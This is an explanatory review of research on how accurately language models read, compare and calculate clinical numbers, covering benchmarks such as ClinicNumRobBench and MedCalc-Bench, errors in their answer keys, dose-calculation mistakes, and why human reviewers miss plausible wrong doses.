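Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, tested how well 17 models read and compare values. Their benchmark, ClinicNumRobBench, uses the vital signs of 200 real emergency patients in the US, each with 1 to 50 sets of readings. The researchers wrote the same readings in three formats. The structured format lists labelled fields, like an export from a hospital database. The fixed format puts every set of readings into the same sentence, with full names and units. The note-style format uses passages from real clinical notes, with the numbers replaced by the test patients' readings, so a blood pressure might appear as "BP 120/70" in one place and in full in another.

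The questions cover four operations. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored as follows:

| Operation | Example | Structured | Fixed sentence | Note-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Heart rate at a given time | 100% | 100% | 98.75% |
| Arithmetic | Average pressure in the arteries at a given time | 97.33% | 98.00% | 93.50% |
| Comparison | When oxygen first dropped below a cut-off | 86.67% | 84.75% | 72.22% |
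| Counting | How many readings showed a fast heart rate | 78.61% | 79.60% | 62.19% |

GPT-5 could nearly always find a single value, even in messy notes, but it did much worse when it had to go through all of a patient's readings. Small error rates add up in such tasks. For example, some counting questions require a calculation for every reading, such as dividing heart rate by blood pressure. A model that gets 97.33% of these calculations right would get ten in a row right only 76% of the time.

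The paper gives the benchmark's size as 1,624 questions, but the task counts add up to 1,424. The scores fit the task counts. For example, 98.75% is exactly 237 of the 240 retrieval questions, and 62.19% is 125 of the 201 counting questions. The mistake therefore seems to be in the total, not the results.

GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and older OpenAI model, scored 95.30% on structured comparisons, beating GPT-5. Some of the "errors" may come from the answer key. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model running in its reasoning mode, both scored 89.58% on questions about when a value was highest and 92.71% on questions about when it was lowest. Identical scores from unrelated models suggest that some questions had more than one defensible answer. For instance, if a patient's heart rate peaked at 110 twice, a key that accepts only one of the two times would mark the other wrong.

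### Why notes cause more errors

To find out what makes notes harder, Nguyen's group changed one feature of the fixed sentence at a time and repeated the counting questions. Changing the punctuation or the order of the vital signs made little difference. Abbreviations and missing units caused more errors, especially together. Both changes remove clues about what a number measures. "Oxygen saturation 98%" is unambiguous, but 98 alone could also be a heart rate or a temperature in Fahrenheit.

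With both changes, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, fell from 59.7% to 44.8%. GPT-4.1-mini fell less, from 82.1% to 79.2%, but it scored 71.6% on the full note-style records. Abbreviations and missing units therefore explain less than a third of its drop on those records. Length may explain some of the rest, since the note-style records were almost three times as long as the fixed sentences.

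Faulty notes may also have lowered the scores. The researchers checked 100 samples of the converted text by hand and found 96 correct. If 4% of the notes contain a mistake, a question about one reading is rarely affected, but a patient with ten readings has about a one-in-three chance of at least one faulty note. Many of those mistakes would not change the answer, but GPT-5's 16-point drop on counting probably still overstates the effect of the format.

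Questions about when a value first dropped below a cut-off were the hardest comparisons for 9 of the 14 models with a detailed breakdown. If a patient's oxygen readings are 95, 91, 88 and 93 and the cut-off is 92, the correct answer is the time of the 91. A model that picks the lowest value will give the time of the 88, and one that reverses the inequality will give the time of the 95. Two stronger models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, answered all these questions correctly when the records were in the fixed format, but fell to 85% and 79% on note-style text.

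Medical fine-tuning, which is extra training on medical material, often made small models worse with numbers. These are scores on structured records, with the score of the model before its medical training in brackets:

| Medical model (original model) | Arithmetic | Comparison | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediPhi (Phi-3.5-mini) | 22.0% (75.8%) | 29.5% (53.3%) | 15.9% (55.2%) |
| MedGemma 4B (Gemma 3 4B) | 71.3% (79.2%) | 1.6% (63.5%) | 15.9% (41.8%) |
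| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B (Llama 3.1 8B) | 59.8% (60.8%) | 49.6% (18.4%) | 35.3% (15.9%) |

HuatuoGPT-o1 improved on two of the three tasks, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that its training included worked reasoning. MedGemma's 1.6% is too low to be a fair measure of its ability to compare numbers. No patient had more than 50 readings, so guessing among them at random would score at least 2%. MedGemma probably often failed to give the date and time in the exact format the grading software required. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that a model tuned for medicine reads charts better than the model it came from.

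### The right number under the wrong name

A model can copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong test. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes a model that read a haemoglobin result as haemoglobin A1c and gave the patient a diabetes code. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and a healthy adult has roughly 12 to 17 grams per decilitre. Haemoglobin A1c is the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, and 6.5% or more indicates diabetes. Almost any healthy haemoglobin result would therefore suggest severe diabetes if it were read as A1c. A reviewer who checked only that the number appeared in the record would miss the error.

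*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports an overall error rate for answering questions from patients' records, but no separate rate for numbers. An automated grader marked 78 of 1,664 answers wrong, and a cancer specialist judged 48 of those errors clinically significant, about 3% of all answers. These counts exclude any errors the grader missed, and *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that automated graders find misreported clinical values particularly hard to catch.

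### Applying a cut-off to a radiology report

Models do much better when they have one report and one clear rule. *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks* (Nowroozi, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on six tasks, with 300 radiology reports for each task. In three tasks, the models had to extract a number, such as the width of the common bile duct, which carries bile to the gut. In the other three, they had to apply a cut-off that the researchers supplied.

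| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | o1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract lowest bone-density score | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Extract widest bile duct measurement | 86.0% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Extract largest lung nodule | 95.3% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Judge whether a PET scan shows high activity | 62.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 99.7% |
| Judge whether the patient has osteoporosis | 79.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |
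| Judge whether the bile duct is too wide | 96.0% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

A fabricated number can lead to a wrong diagnosis, as Llama's results on PET scans show. These scans measure how much of a radioactive tracer each part of the body takes up, and Llama was supposed to flag any uptake value above 5 outside areas where high uptake is normal. In 75 cases, it assumed a value that was not in the report. It wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the scans that had no highly active area.

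GPT-5-mini and o1-mini made no visible mistakes in calculating or comparing. Their few errors mostly involved medical terms and the layout of reports. For example, models mistook an image number for a measurement, or used the measurement of a different bile duct. Better arithmetic would not prevent these extraction errors.

The tasks were easier than those in ClinicNumRobBench. Each involved a single report, and the judgement tasks needed only a yes or no. Only 41 of the 300 ultrasound reports described a widened duct, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 86%. The researchers also told the models to ignore earlier measurements, because some had used old values in trial runs. A doctor typing a quick question might not add that instruction.

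Asking for the number alone, as a hospital might to feed it into other software, made the weaker models less reliable. Llama's accuracy on bone-density scores fell from 98.7% to 37.3%, partly because the researchers now marked any extra words as an error. GPT-5-mini's accuracy stayed at 99.0%.

### Why a normal range has no single correct value

A laboratory usually sets a reference range to include the middle 95% of results from healthy people, so one healthy person in 20 will have a result outside it. A healthy person who has ten unrelated tests has a 40% chance of at least one "abnormal" result.

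The range also depends on whom the laboratory tested and how. For alanine aminotransferase (ALT), an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells, many laboratories set the upper limit at about 40 units per litre or higher, while the American College of Gastroenterology recommends 29 to 33 for men and 19 to 25 for women. A woman's ALT of 38 is normal by the first standard and about 50% over the limit by the second. A chatbot that gives 40 as the limit is repeating a real figure, but whether that figure is right for her depends on facts the question may not include. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026), a review of AI in clinical chemistry, counts inaccurate reference information as a form of hallucination and notes that laboratory reports often depend on the method or instrument. The safest range to use is usually the one printed on the patient's own report.

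A result within the reference range can also be a warning sign. If a man's creatinine rises from 65 to 100 µmol/L in two days, both values may be normal, but the increase of more than half meets the usual definition of acute kidney injury. *ClinicalMC* (2026), which tests models on cases that develop over time, sorted 200 errors into types, one of which was failing to notice small but important changes like this.

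### Google's liver-test ranges

In January 2026, the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave misleading normal ranges for liver blood tests. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) dates the incident to 2 January. The summary of liver test ranges did not account for the reader's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. The charity British Liver Trust (2026) had identified the problem in early 2025. Its chief executive, Pamela Healy, warned that people with serious liver disease might think their results were normal and skip a follow-up appointment.

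Google removed the AI summaries for two searches about the normal range for liver tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither search produced a summary any longer. But The Independent found that slight rewordings, such as "lft reference range", still did. Google said it was reviewing those too, and by 29 January the charity reported that Google had adjusted its liver-test summaries.

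Google disputed that the summaries were generally wrong, saying its clinicians had found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. It also complained that many of the Guardian's examples were incomplete, according to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*. None of these three outlets printed the ranges, so their readers can't judge how far off the numbers were.

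Google and its critics could both be right, because a range copied accurately from a reputable website would pass a citation check but still be wrong for a reader whose laboratory uses another method. The charity also pointed out that people with serious liver disease can have normal results, and that the summaries did not warn them of this. That objection would apply even if the range were right for the reader.

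### When a threshold is slightly off

A wrong threshold matters only for patients whose results lie between the wrong value and the right one. Nowroozi's osteoporosis task is a realistic example. From age 50, the diagnosis depends on a cut-off of −2.5 on the T-score, which compares a person's bone density with that of young adults. For younger people, the researchers used a cut-off of −2.0 on the Z-score, which compares them with others of their own age.

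Suppose a 62-year-old woman has a T-score of −2.2, no previous fractures and a low risk of future ones. With the correct cut-off of −2.5, she has low bone density but not osteoporosis, and US guidance would not normally recommend a drug. If a model uses −2.0 instead, it will diagnose osteoporosis. She could then spend years taking alendronate, which can irritate the gullet and, rarely, lead to a fracture of the thigh bone. The same model would give the right answer for a woman with a score of −1.0 or −3.0.

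A large evaluation can miss such an error if few of the patients have results near the cut-off. Researchers could detect it by testing pairs of invented patients who differ only in whether a result is just above or just below each threshold, but they would have to leave the threshold out of the prompt. Nowroozi's group supplied it, and so did the ClinicNumRobBench questions about when a value first crossed a cut-off, so high scores on those tests don't show that a model knows the right cut-off. The cardiology and NHS studies described earlier gave the models no guideline to consult, and they did find wrong thresholds.

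### Questioning an impossible value

Sometimes the wrong number comes from the user, and the model has to notice it. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, as one of several ways of trying to make models fail. They took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and changed one number to an impossible one, such as a body temperature of 48°C. They also added a new correct answer, which said that the text contained false or impossible information. The 16 models tested included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both from spring 2025.

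Pan's group found this change highly effective at causing errors in exam questions and open-ended health questions. Their headline failure rates, 94% for exam questions and 76% for open-ended ones, combine it with other tricks, such as misleading hints and irrelevant details, so they don't measure how often a model accepts an impossible value. In the open-ended test, an answer failed if it no longer met a medical criterion that the original answer had met, so a model could question the temperature and still fail. The exam version was easier than real use in one respect, because the extra option alerted the model to a possible mistake.

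A model that flags impossible values could catch some serious errors, such as a creatinine of 134 entered in mg/dL instead of µmol/L. It could also catch some of its own errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) traces a mistake in the answer key of MedCalc-Bench, the test of medical calculations, to an impossible albumin level that GPT-4 had extracted from a patient's notes. GPT-4 may have mistaken haemoglobin, another blood protein, for albumin. But if someone types a potassium of 4.5 when the laboratory reported 5.4, the number looks normal, and the mistake can be found only by checking the original report.

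## Formulas, arithmetic and units

A model that reads a laboratory value correctly can still get a wrong number when it puts the value into a formula. Suppose a 70-year-old woman needs enoxaparin for a clot. She weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 156 µmol/L, which the model has to convert to 1.765 mg/dL by dividing by 88.4. The Cockcroft–Gault formula then gives a creatinine clearance of 28.1 mL/min. That is below the cut-off of 30, so she should get 60 mg a day instead of 120 mg.

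| Mistake | Clearance (mL/min) | Enoxaparin per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 60 mg |
| Leaves out the factor of 0.85 for women | 33.1 | 120 mg |
| Uses an earlier creatinine of 124 µmol/L | 35.3 | 120 mg |
| Enters 156 without converting it to mg/dL | 0.32 | 60 mg |

Only the last result looks absurd. Results of 33.1 and 35.3 are ordinary for a woman of her age with kidney disease, and either one doubles her dose.

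Unit errors aren't always so easy to spot. If the woman's notes give her weight as 132 pounds and the model reads that as kilograms, her clearance comes out at 61.8, which is unremarkable for a 70-year-old. The model would probably use the same weight for the dose and recommend 132 mg twice a day, more than four times the correct daily amount.

### MedCalc-Bench and its 5% tolerance

MedCalc-Bench, released in 2024, is the most widely used public test of calculations like this one. Each question pairs a patient note from a published case report with one of 55 popular calculators from the website MDCalc. Some calculators are equations, such as Cockcroft–Gault, and others are scoring rules that add up points for age, symptoms and test results. An equation's result counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference answer, but a score must match exactly.

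For the woman above, the accepted range would be 26.7 to 29.5, so all three wrong results would fail. But 5% is too loose for quantities that the body keeps within narrow limits. Wang and colleagues describe a 57-year-old man with a sodium of 127 mmol/L and a very high blood glucose of 527 mg/dL. High glucose dilutes the sodium in the blood, so doctors correct for it:

$$127+0.024\times(527-100)\approx 137.2$$

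The tested model calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 ≈ 135.4. It used the wrong coefficient and did not subtract 100, and the two mistakes partly cancelled out. The 5% rule accepts any answer from 130.4 to 144.1, which is wider than the normal range for sodium, about 135 to 145.

The rule can also reject a sensible answer. For patients with a normal body mass index, the benchmark's Cockcroft–Gault question requires the lower of actual weight and an "ideal" weight based on height. If the woman is 165 cm tall, her ideal weight is 56.9 kg and her clearance becomes 26.7. The accepted range is then 25.3 to 28.0, so a model that used her actual weight and answered 28.1 would get no credit, even though both results lead to the same dose.

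### Marking each step

Wang's group changed the marking so that a correct result reached by faulty steps no longer passed. They first removed 108 faulty questions, with clinicians checking the doubtful ones, which left 940. A DeepSeek model then checked the formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the final result, and an answer passed only if all four were right. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, so about three in ten of the answers that had passed on their final result failed once the steps counted too.

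Marking errors may explain some of the drop. On a sample of 46 answers, the marker's judgments of the extracted values matched those of medical experts 78.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 84.8% of the time. For formulas, the marker's judgments matched the experts' 90.2% of the time, and the experts again agreed with each other 84.8% of the time.

The same researchers built MedRaC, a system that looks up the formula in a library and has the model write Python code for the arithmetic. They counted the errors that Llama 3.1 8B made with and without each part. One answer could contain several errors.

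| Type of error | Model alone | Code only | Formula only | Both (MedRaC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Adjustment for sex, race or similar | 148 | 93 | 44 | 43 |
| Wrong value from the note | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |

Running code removed most of the arithmetic errors but only 11% of the unit errors, while supplying the formula removed 48% of the unit errors. A program can easily divide by 88.4, but only if the model's code includes the conversion to mg/dL that the formula requires. Omitting the factor of 0.85 is a similar mistake, and supplying the formula again worked better than running code.

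Neither remedy did much to stop the model from taking wrong values from the note, the kind of error that would put the woman's old creatinine into the calculation. With code alone, the model made more of these errors than it did with no help.

The formula library also mattered more than the code for overall accuracy. MedRaC scored 64.7% with both parts, 53.1% without the code and 25.6% without the library. This test seems to have used GPT-4o-mini, since the totals match that model's results.

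### Supplying the formula

Doctors don't memorise most of these formulas; they type the patient's values into a calculator. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (March 2026), Krohn-Grimberghe therefore argues that models should be tested open-book. The audit's prompt included the benchmark's own specification of each calculator, with its formula, inputs and units. The questions came from MedCalc-Bench Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark with 1,100 test questions.

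GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Its successor, GLM-4.7, rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a subsample of 275 questions. Detailed instructions on how to work through the note made little further difference.

To estimate how high a score could go, Krohn-Grimberghe took the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong in its best run and gave them to GPT-5.2, with search and other tools. GPT-5.2 solved 140 of them, which together with the 902 that GLM-4.6V had answered correctly gives a score of 94.7%. Of the 58 questions left, 19 had faults in the answer key or the grading and 10 were ambiguous. Counting those 29 as correct raises the score to 97.4%. Both figures assume that GPT-5.2 would also have solved the 902 questions it was not given, which is likely but untested.

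The audit then attributes about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and 3 to 5 to extracting values from the note. This split is much less certain than the gain from supplying the formula. Both GLM models could run Python without being asked, and GLM-4.6V may have done so without showing it. If it did, its score of 51.9% already included help with the arithmetic. GLM-4.7's starting score was close to 34.8%, the best direct-prompting result on a Stanford leaderboard, and supplying the formula added 49.5 points for that model instead of 30.

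The figure for arithmetic is also hard to defend. It is the gap between the GLM models and GPT-5.2 when both have the formula, but part of that gap may come from GPT-5.2 reading the notes better. If so, extraction accounts for more of the weaker models' errors than the split attributes to it. Some of what the audit counts as recall is also a choice between versions of a formula. Several formulas for kidney function and liver disease have an older and a newer version, and the specification identified which one the answer key used.

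In one of the audit's examples, a 51-year-old man had a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL at a clinic visit in July 2016 and 2.0 at an emergency visit six days later. The test requires the value from the first emergency visit or hospital stay, but GLM-4.7 used the one from the clinic, which doubled his calculated clearance from 30.3 to 60.6. When the prompt spelled out the rule and asked for a timeline of visits, the model used the right value. But a rule written for this test could do harm elsewhere, because a doctor choosing a dose generally needs the latest creatinine.

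### Mistakes in the answer key

Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the code that calculates MedCalc-Bench's reference answers. Several are the kinds of mistake that models make.

The most dangerous error concerns fentanyl, a strong opioid. Doctors compare opioids by converting each dose to the equivalent amount of morphine. For fentanyl patches, the code multiplied by 0.13 instead of the correct factor, 2.4. A patch that delivers 25 mcg an hour is equivalent to 60 mg of morphine a day, but the code would convert it to about 3 mg. US conversion tables list 0.13 for fentanyl tablets that dissolve in the mouth, so the programmer may have copied a real number from the wrong row.

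A calculator for insulin resistance multiplied by a conversion factor when it should have divided. The result was wrong by the square of the factor, which is worse than not converting at all. Another calculator had two digits swapped in the molecular weight of bilirubin, 548.66 instead of 584.66. This changes the conversion by only about 6%, so the results would look normal. One score gave no patient any points for liver disease because of a misspelling, "liver_diease".

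At least one of the corrections is debatable. CURB-65, a score for the severity of pneumonia, gives a point for a high level of urea in the blood. The audit changed the cut-off from above 19 mg/dL to above 20. The score's original cut-off is 7 mmol/L, which is 19.6 mg/dL, so both versions are rounded. A patient with exactly 20 mg/dL has 7.1 mmol/L and should get the point, but the corrected code no longer gives it.

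A larger Stanford-led check of the original answers, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, suggests that such faults were common. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out every answer five times without seeing the answer key, and the researchers estimate that at least 27% of the original test answers were wrong or belonged to questions that had no answer. One question asked for the sodium correction for high blood glucose in a woman whose glucose was dangerously low. Physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the new answer in 74% and the original in 20%.

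These faults made models look worse than they were. In February 2026, four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% when graded against the original answers, 16 to 23 points lower than against the new ones. The new scores may be somewhat too high, though, because most of the new answers came from Gemini without a physician's check, and other models could share its misreadings.

Some questions have more than one defensible answer. To convert methadone to morphine, older US guidance multiplied doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while the current guidance uses 4.7. A patient on 80 mg of methadone a day is therefore taking the equivalent of 960 mg of morphine under the older guidance, or 376 mg under the current guidance. Some states still publish the older figures.

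Models can also learn wrong reference answers, because developers use benchmarks for training. The Stanford group trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same questions, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones. On the 50 cases that physicians had worked through, the first copy got 38.4% right and the second 51.9%. On a set of 887 questions marked with the new answers, they scored 62.6% and 71.4%.

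### Practising on invented patients

Training on calculations doesn't necessarily help with real notes. Mao and colleagues built MedCalc-Env, a program that invents patients by drawing random values, calculates the correct result and rewards a model for coming within 1% of it. After this training, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 25.4% to 40.8% on a test the researchers generated with the same program, but fell from 21.5% to 20.0% on MedCalc-Bench. The most likely reason is that the practice questions list the values the model needs, while in MedCalc-Bench it has to find them in long notes. The practice questions were also in Chinese, and the benchmark is in English. The researchers list unit conversion among the remaining weaknesses.

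Random values can also produce impossible patients. In one of the group's example answers, the sodium is 1,793.74 mEq/L, about 13 times the normal level. The model puts it into the formula for the concentration of the blood (osmolality) and answers 3,607.4 without noting that the sodium level is impossible. The program rewards such an answer, so the training may teach a model to accept impossible inputs.

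In another example answer, the trained model calculated a CURB-65 score for a patient with low blood pressure, which earns a point. It wrote that the patient did not meet the blood-pressure criterion, but gave the point anyway and reached the correct total of 3.

### Code that runs but gives wrong answers

A program does arithmetic reliably, but one written by a model can still contain a wrong formula. Zhong, Luo and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (October 2026). In their system, one model writes a Python calculator for each of MedCalc-Bench's 55 formulas. A small model, Qwen3-8B with extra training, then reads each patient note and fills in the values.

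The study compared calculators that GPT-5.5 wrote directly with calculators that three models wrote after looking up the formula online. In the second approach, the system also ran each calculator on eight practice questions and sent any failures back to the model to fix.

| Calculators written by | Crashes | Correct when given the right inputs | Correct when Qwen3-8B read the note |
|---|---|---|---|
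| GPT-5.5, no lookup or repair | 0 | 74.45% | 73.27% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, lookup and repair | 21 | 84.45% | 76.18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, lookup and repair | 4 | 89.00% | 82.82% |
| GPT-5.5, lookup and repair | 0 | 94.91% | 86.73% |

GPT-5.5's first set of calculators never crashed, but it answered a quarter of the questions incorrectly even with perfect inputs. Qwen3.5-Plus's calculators crashed 21 times but were right more often. Code can run without an error message and still produce wrong numbers. A crash is arguably safer than a wrong answer, because the user knows that something went wrong.

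One of the remaining mistakes changed a steroid dose. A patient was taking 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone by mouth, and the task was to find the equivalent dose of dexamethasone. Since 20 mg of hydrocortisone is usually considered equivalent to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, the answer is about 6.1 mg. But GPT-5.5's code checked whether the drug's name contained "cortisone" before it checked for "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program treated the drug as cortisone, a weaker steroid, and returned 4.89 mg, which looks plausible but is a fifth too low.

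The benchmark's answer to this question, 6.029 mg, is also slightly low. Its code appears to round the conversion factor from 0.0375 to 0.037, and Krohn-Grimberghe's audit lists a rounding error in the steroid calculator.

If a bug of this kind affects one in ten questions for a given calculator, there is a 43% chance that it won't show up in eight random practice questions. Testers would do better to choose cases deliberately, with at least one for every drug, unit and cut-off in the code.

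The best version of the system still got 146 of the 1,100 questions wrong. In 80 of them, Qwen3-8B had misread the note. It missed one patient's high cholesterol, for example, because the note mentioned only that he took atorvastatin, a drug that lowers it. In the other 66, all the inputs were right and the error came later. Some of these errors involved dates or the format of the answer, so not all were wrong numbers.

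The system's score of 86.73% is about the same as the 86.24% that Zhong and colleagues cite for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote and ran its own Python code. Early results on the benchmark were much lower (GPT-4 scored 50.9% in 2024), but part of the improvement comes from the corrected answer key. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

### When nobody names the formula

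MedCalc-Bench specifies what to calculate, but a doctor who asks whether a patient's enoxaparin dose is right probably won't mention Cockcroft–Gault or say which creatinine value to use. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 118 more open-ended tasks. Given a loosely worded question about a patient, such as how serious their chest pain was, the model had to choose the calculators, find the values in a hospital-style database and work out the results. It could search the web and run Python.

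Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did best. On average it chose 67% of the right calculators and found 71% of the data they needed, but it got only 34% of the results right. GPT-5 got 27% right and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. An error at any stage carries over into the result, so a model's score for results is bound to be lower than its scores for choosing calculators and finding data.

The models hardly ever looked up a formula. Opus 4.5 searched the web about once in every 12 tasks, and several models never or almost never did. They relied on memory for the formulas, the part that had lowered the GLM models' scores by 30 points or more in Krohn-Grimberghe's audit. Python use ranged from about four times per task for Opus 4.5 to about once in 17 tasks for GPT-5. Llama 3.1 70B used Python more than three times per task but got only 1% of its results right.

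The low scores probably overstate how often the models would mislead a doctor. GPT-5 drafted the sequence of calculators for each task and people reviewed it, but a model could still lose marks for choosing a different calculator that a doctor would find just as useful. But Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 invent much of the patient data, so the records may be tidier than real ones, which would make the tasks easier.

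## Why people overlook a plausible wrong number

The faulty steroid code returned 4.89 mg of dexamethasone when the patient needed about 6.1 mg. A doctor could catch the error by noticing the size of the number, recomputing the dose, or looking it up.

Judging a dose by its size takes a second or two and only a rough memory of the usual doses, but it would not help here because doctors often prescribe both 4 mg and 6 mg of dexamethasone. Recomputing the dose takes longer but would expose the error, provided the doctor uses the right conversion ratio between the two steroids. A doctor who copies the ratio from the model's explanation will also copy any mistake in it. Looking up the ratio is safer but requires finding the right row of the right table, and the programmer behind MedCalc-Bench's fentanyl factor may have used the wrong row or table.

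Checking whether a drug exists is usually much quicker than checking a dose, because a pharmacist can do it without knowing anything about the patient. To check a dose of enoxaparin, the pharmacist has to find the entry for treating clots rather than preventing them, read the rule for poor kidney function, and calculate the patient's creatinine clearance from her age, weight and latest creatinine. If the answer also gives a dosing interval and a length of treatment, the pharmacist has to check those too. One search shows whether a cited paper exists, but the pharmacist has to read it to learn whether it supports the dose.

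A complete check can take far longer than a busy clinician has. In a hallucination study by UMass Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-written summary, Clinical Trials Arena reported. Checking a single dose is much faster, but effort still seems to matter. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people deferred to an AI tool more often when its output was harder to verify. If that applies to medical answers, more wrong doses than invented drugs should go unnoticed.

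*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which well-written but wholly fabricated research abstracts convinced acute-care doctors to act on them. Doctors who judge by appearance alone, without running even an easy check, may therefore accept an invented study as readily as a wrong dose.

### An illustration: the plausible range

Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 500 mg, and a reviewer accepts anything from 250 to 1,000 mg without looking it up. The reviewer would catch a dose of 5,000 mg but miss one of 750 mg, which is 50% too high. This range is loose by research standards. *Use of Pediatric Injectable Medicines Guidelines and Associated Medication Administration Errors*, a simulation study, counted any deviation of more than 25% from the recommended dose as a large error.

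The share of errors that this reviewer catches depends on how far off the wrong doses are. Let $r$ be the wrong dose divided by the correct one. The reviewer catches the error if $r$ is below 0.5 or above 2. If $\log_2 r$ follows a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{share caught}=2\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $\sigma$ of 1 means that about two-thirds of the wrong doses are within a factor of two of the correct one.

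| About two-thirds of wrong doses are within a factor of | $\sigma$ | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 32% |
| 4 | 2 | 62% |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row. If a fifth of the errors were tenfold slips and the rest were like those in the first row, the reviewer would catch 24% of the errors, nearly all of them tenfold slips.

As models improve, the errors a reviewer notices can fall faster than the errors they miss. Suppose an older model gives 100 wrong doses in 1,000 answers, and half are outside the plausible range. The reviewer catches those 50 and misses the other 50. A newer model gives only 40 wrong doses in 1,000 answers, with 4 outside the range, so the reviewer catches 4 and misses 36. Patients are safer with the newer model, but the errors caught have fallen by 92%, while the errors missed have fallen by only 28%. A reviewer who judges the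 newer model by the errors they notice will trust it too much.

The illustration centres the range on the correct dose for the patient, but a real reviewer's range probably centres on the drug's usual dose. If a patient with failing kidneys needs only 125 mg, the same reviewer will accept 500 mg, a fourfold overdose, and question the correct 125 mg. Several errors described earlier fit this pattern, such as the 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient producing no urine. ChatGPT's 270 mg of lidocaine was almost seven times what that patient could still safely receive, but it is an ordinary dose for an adult who has had no other anaesthetic.

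Even a tenfold error can look ordinary if doctors use the drug over a wide range of doses. The fatal 625 mcg order for digoxin is an example. Doctors sometimes give that much on the first day of treatment to raise the blood level quickly, which might help explain why a pharmacist overrode the computer's warning.

### How often people catch dose errors

Research on medication safety gives only indirect evidence on whether nurses and pharmacists behave like this reviewer, because none of the studies below compares how often people catch tenfold errors with how often they catch smaller ones.

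The most direct figures come from *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation in which hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid in a room with planted errors. Only 55% noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form, and only 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband did not match the record, so the number was not much harder to catch than the name. Staff could find either mistake by comparing two labels, without knowing the usual dose. The 55% figure also combines wrong strengths with wrong forms, such as a tablet in place of a liquid.

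Reports of real errors suggest that it matters when a wrong dose enters the process. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs*, from 2012, analysed 60 reported errors with injected chemotherapy. Twenty-five began when a doctor prescribed the drug or copied the order, and in 18 of those the dose was too high. All 25 reached the patient. Another 25 began in the pharmacy, where the most common mistake was preparing the wrong drug. Nurses stopped some of the pharmacy errors before the infusion started.

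A likely reason is that a nurse can check the bag against the order. A bag with the wrong drug won't match, but when the order itself is wrong, the bag, label and pump setting all match it. Once a doctor has entered a chatbot's wrong dose as an order, it would be hard to catch for the same reason. The study can't show how often this happens, though, because staff may not report prescribing errors they catch early.

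Human dosing errors, too, can be smaller than tenfold. In *Pediatric Tape*, a small 2015 study, 20 medics from the US National Park Service treated simulated children with and without a measuring tape that converts a child's length into doses. Without the tape, one medic gave 33.75 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, more than twice the usual 15 mg. Another gave three to four times the usual dose of midazolam, a sedative. A reviewer who accepted only doses within a factor of two of the usual one would catch both errors.

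Several other figures look like detection rates but measure something else. In *The Extent of Medication Errors During Hajj*, pharmacists reported 77% of the 43 errors identified in ten days of the 2022 pilgrimage, and nurses reported 23%. *Proportion of medication error reporting and associated factors among nurses* cites a questionnaire study in Taiwan in which nurses intercepted 86% of errors. The gap between 23% and 86% is too wide to reflect nurses' skill alone, and neither figure can include errors nobody noticed.

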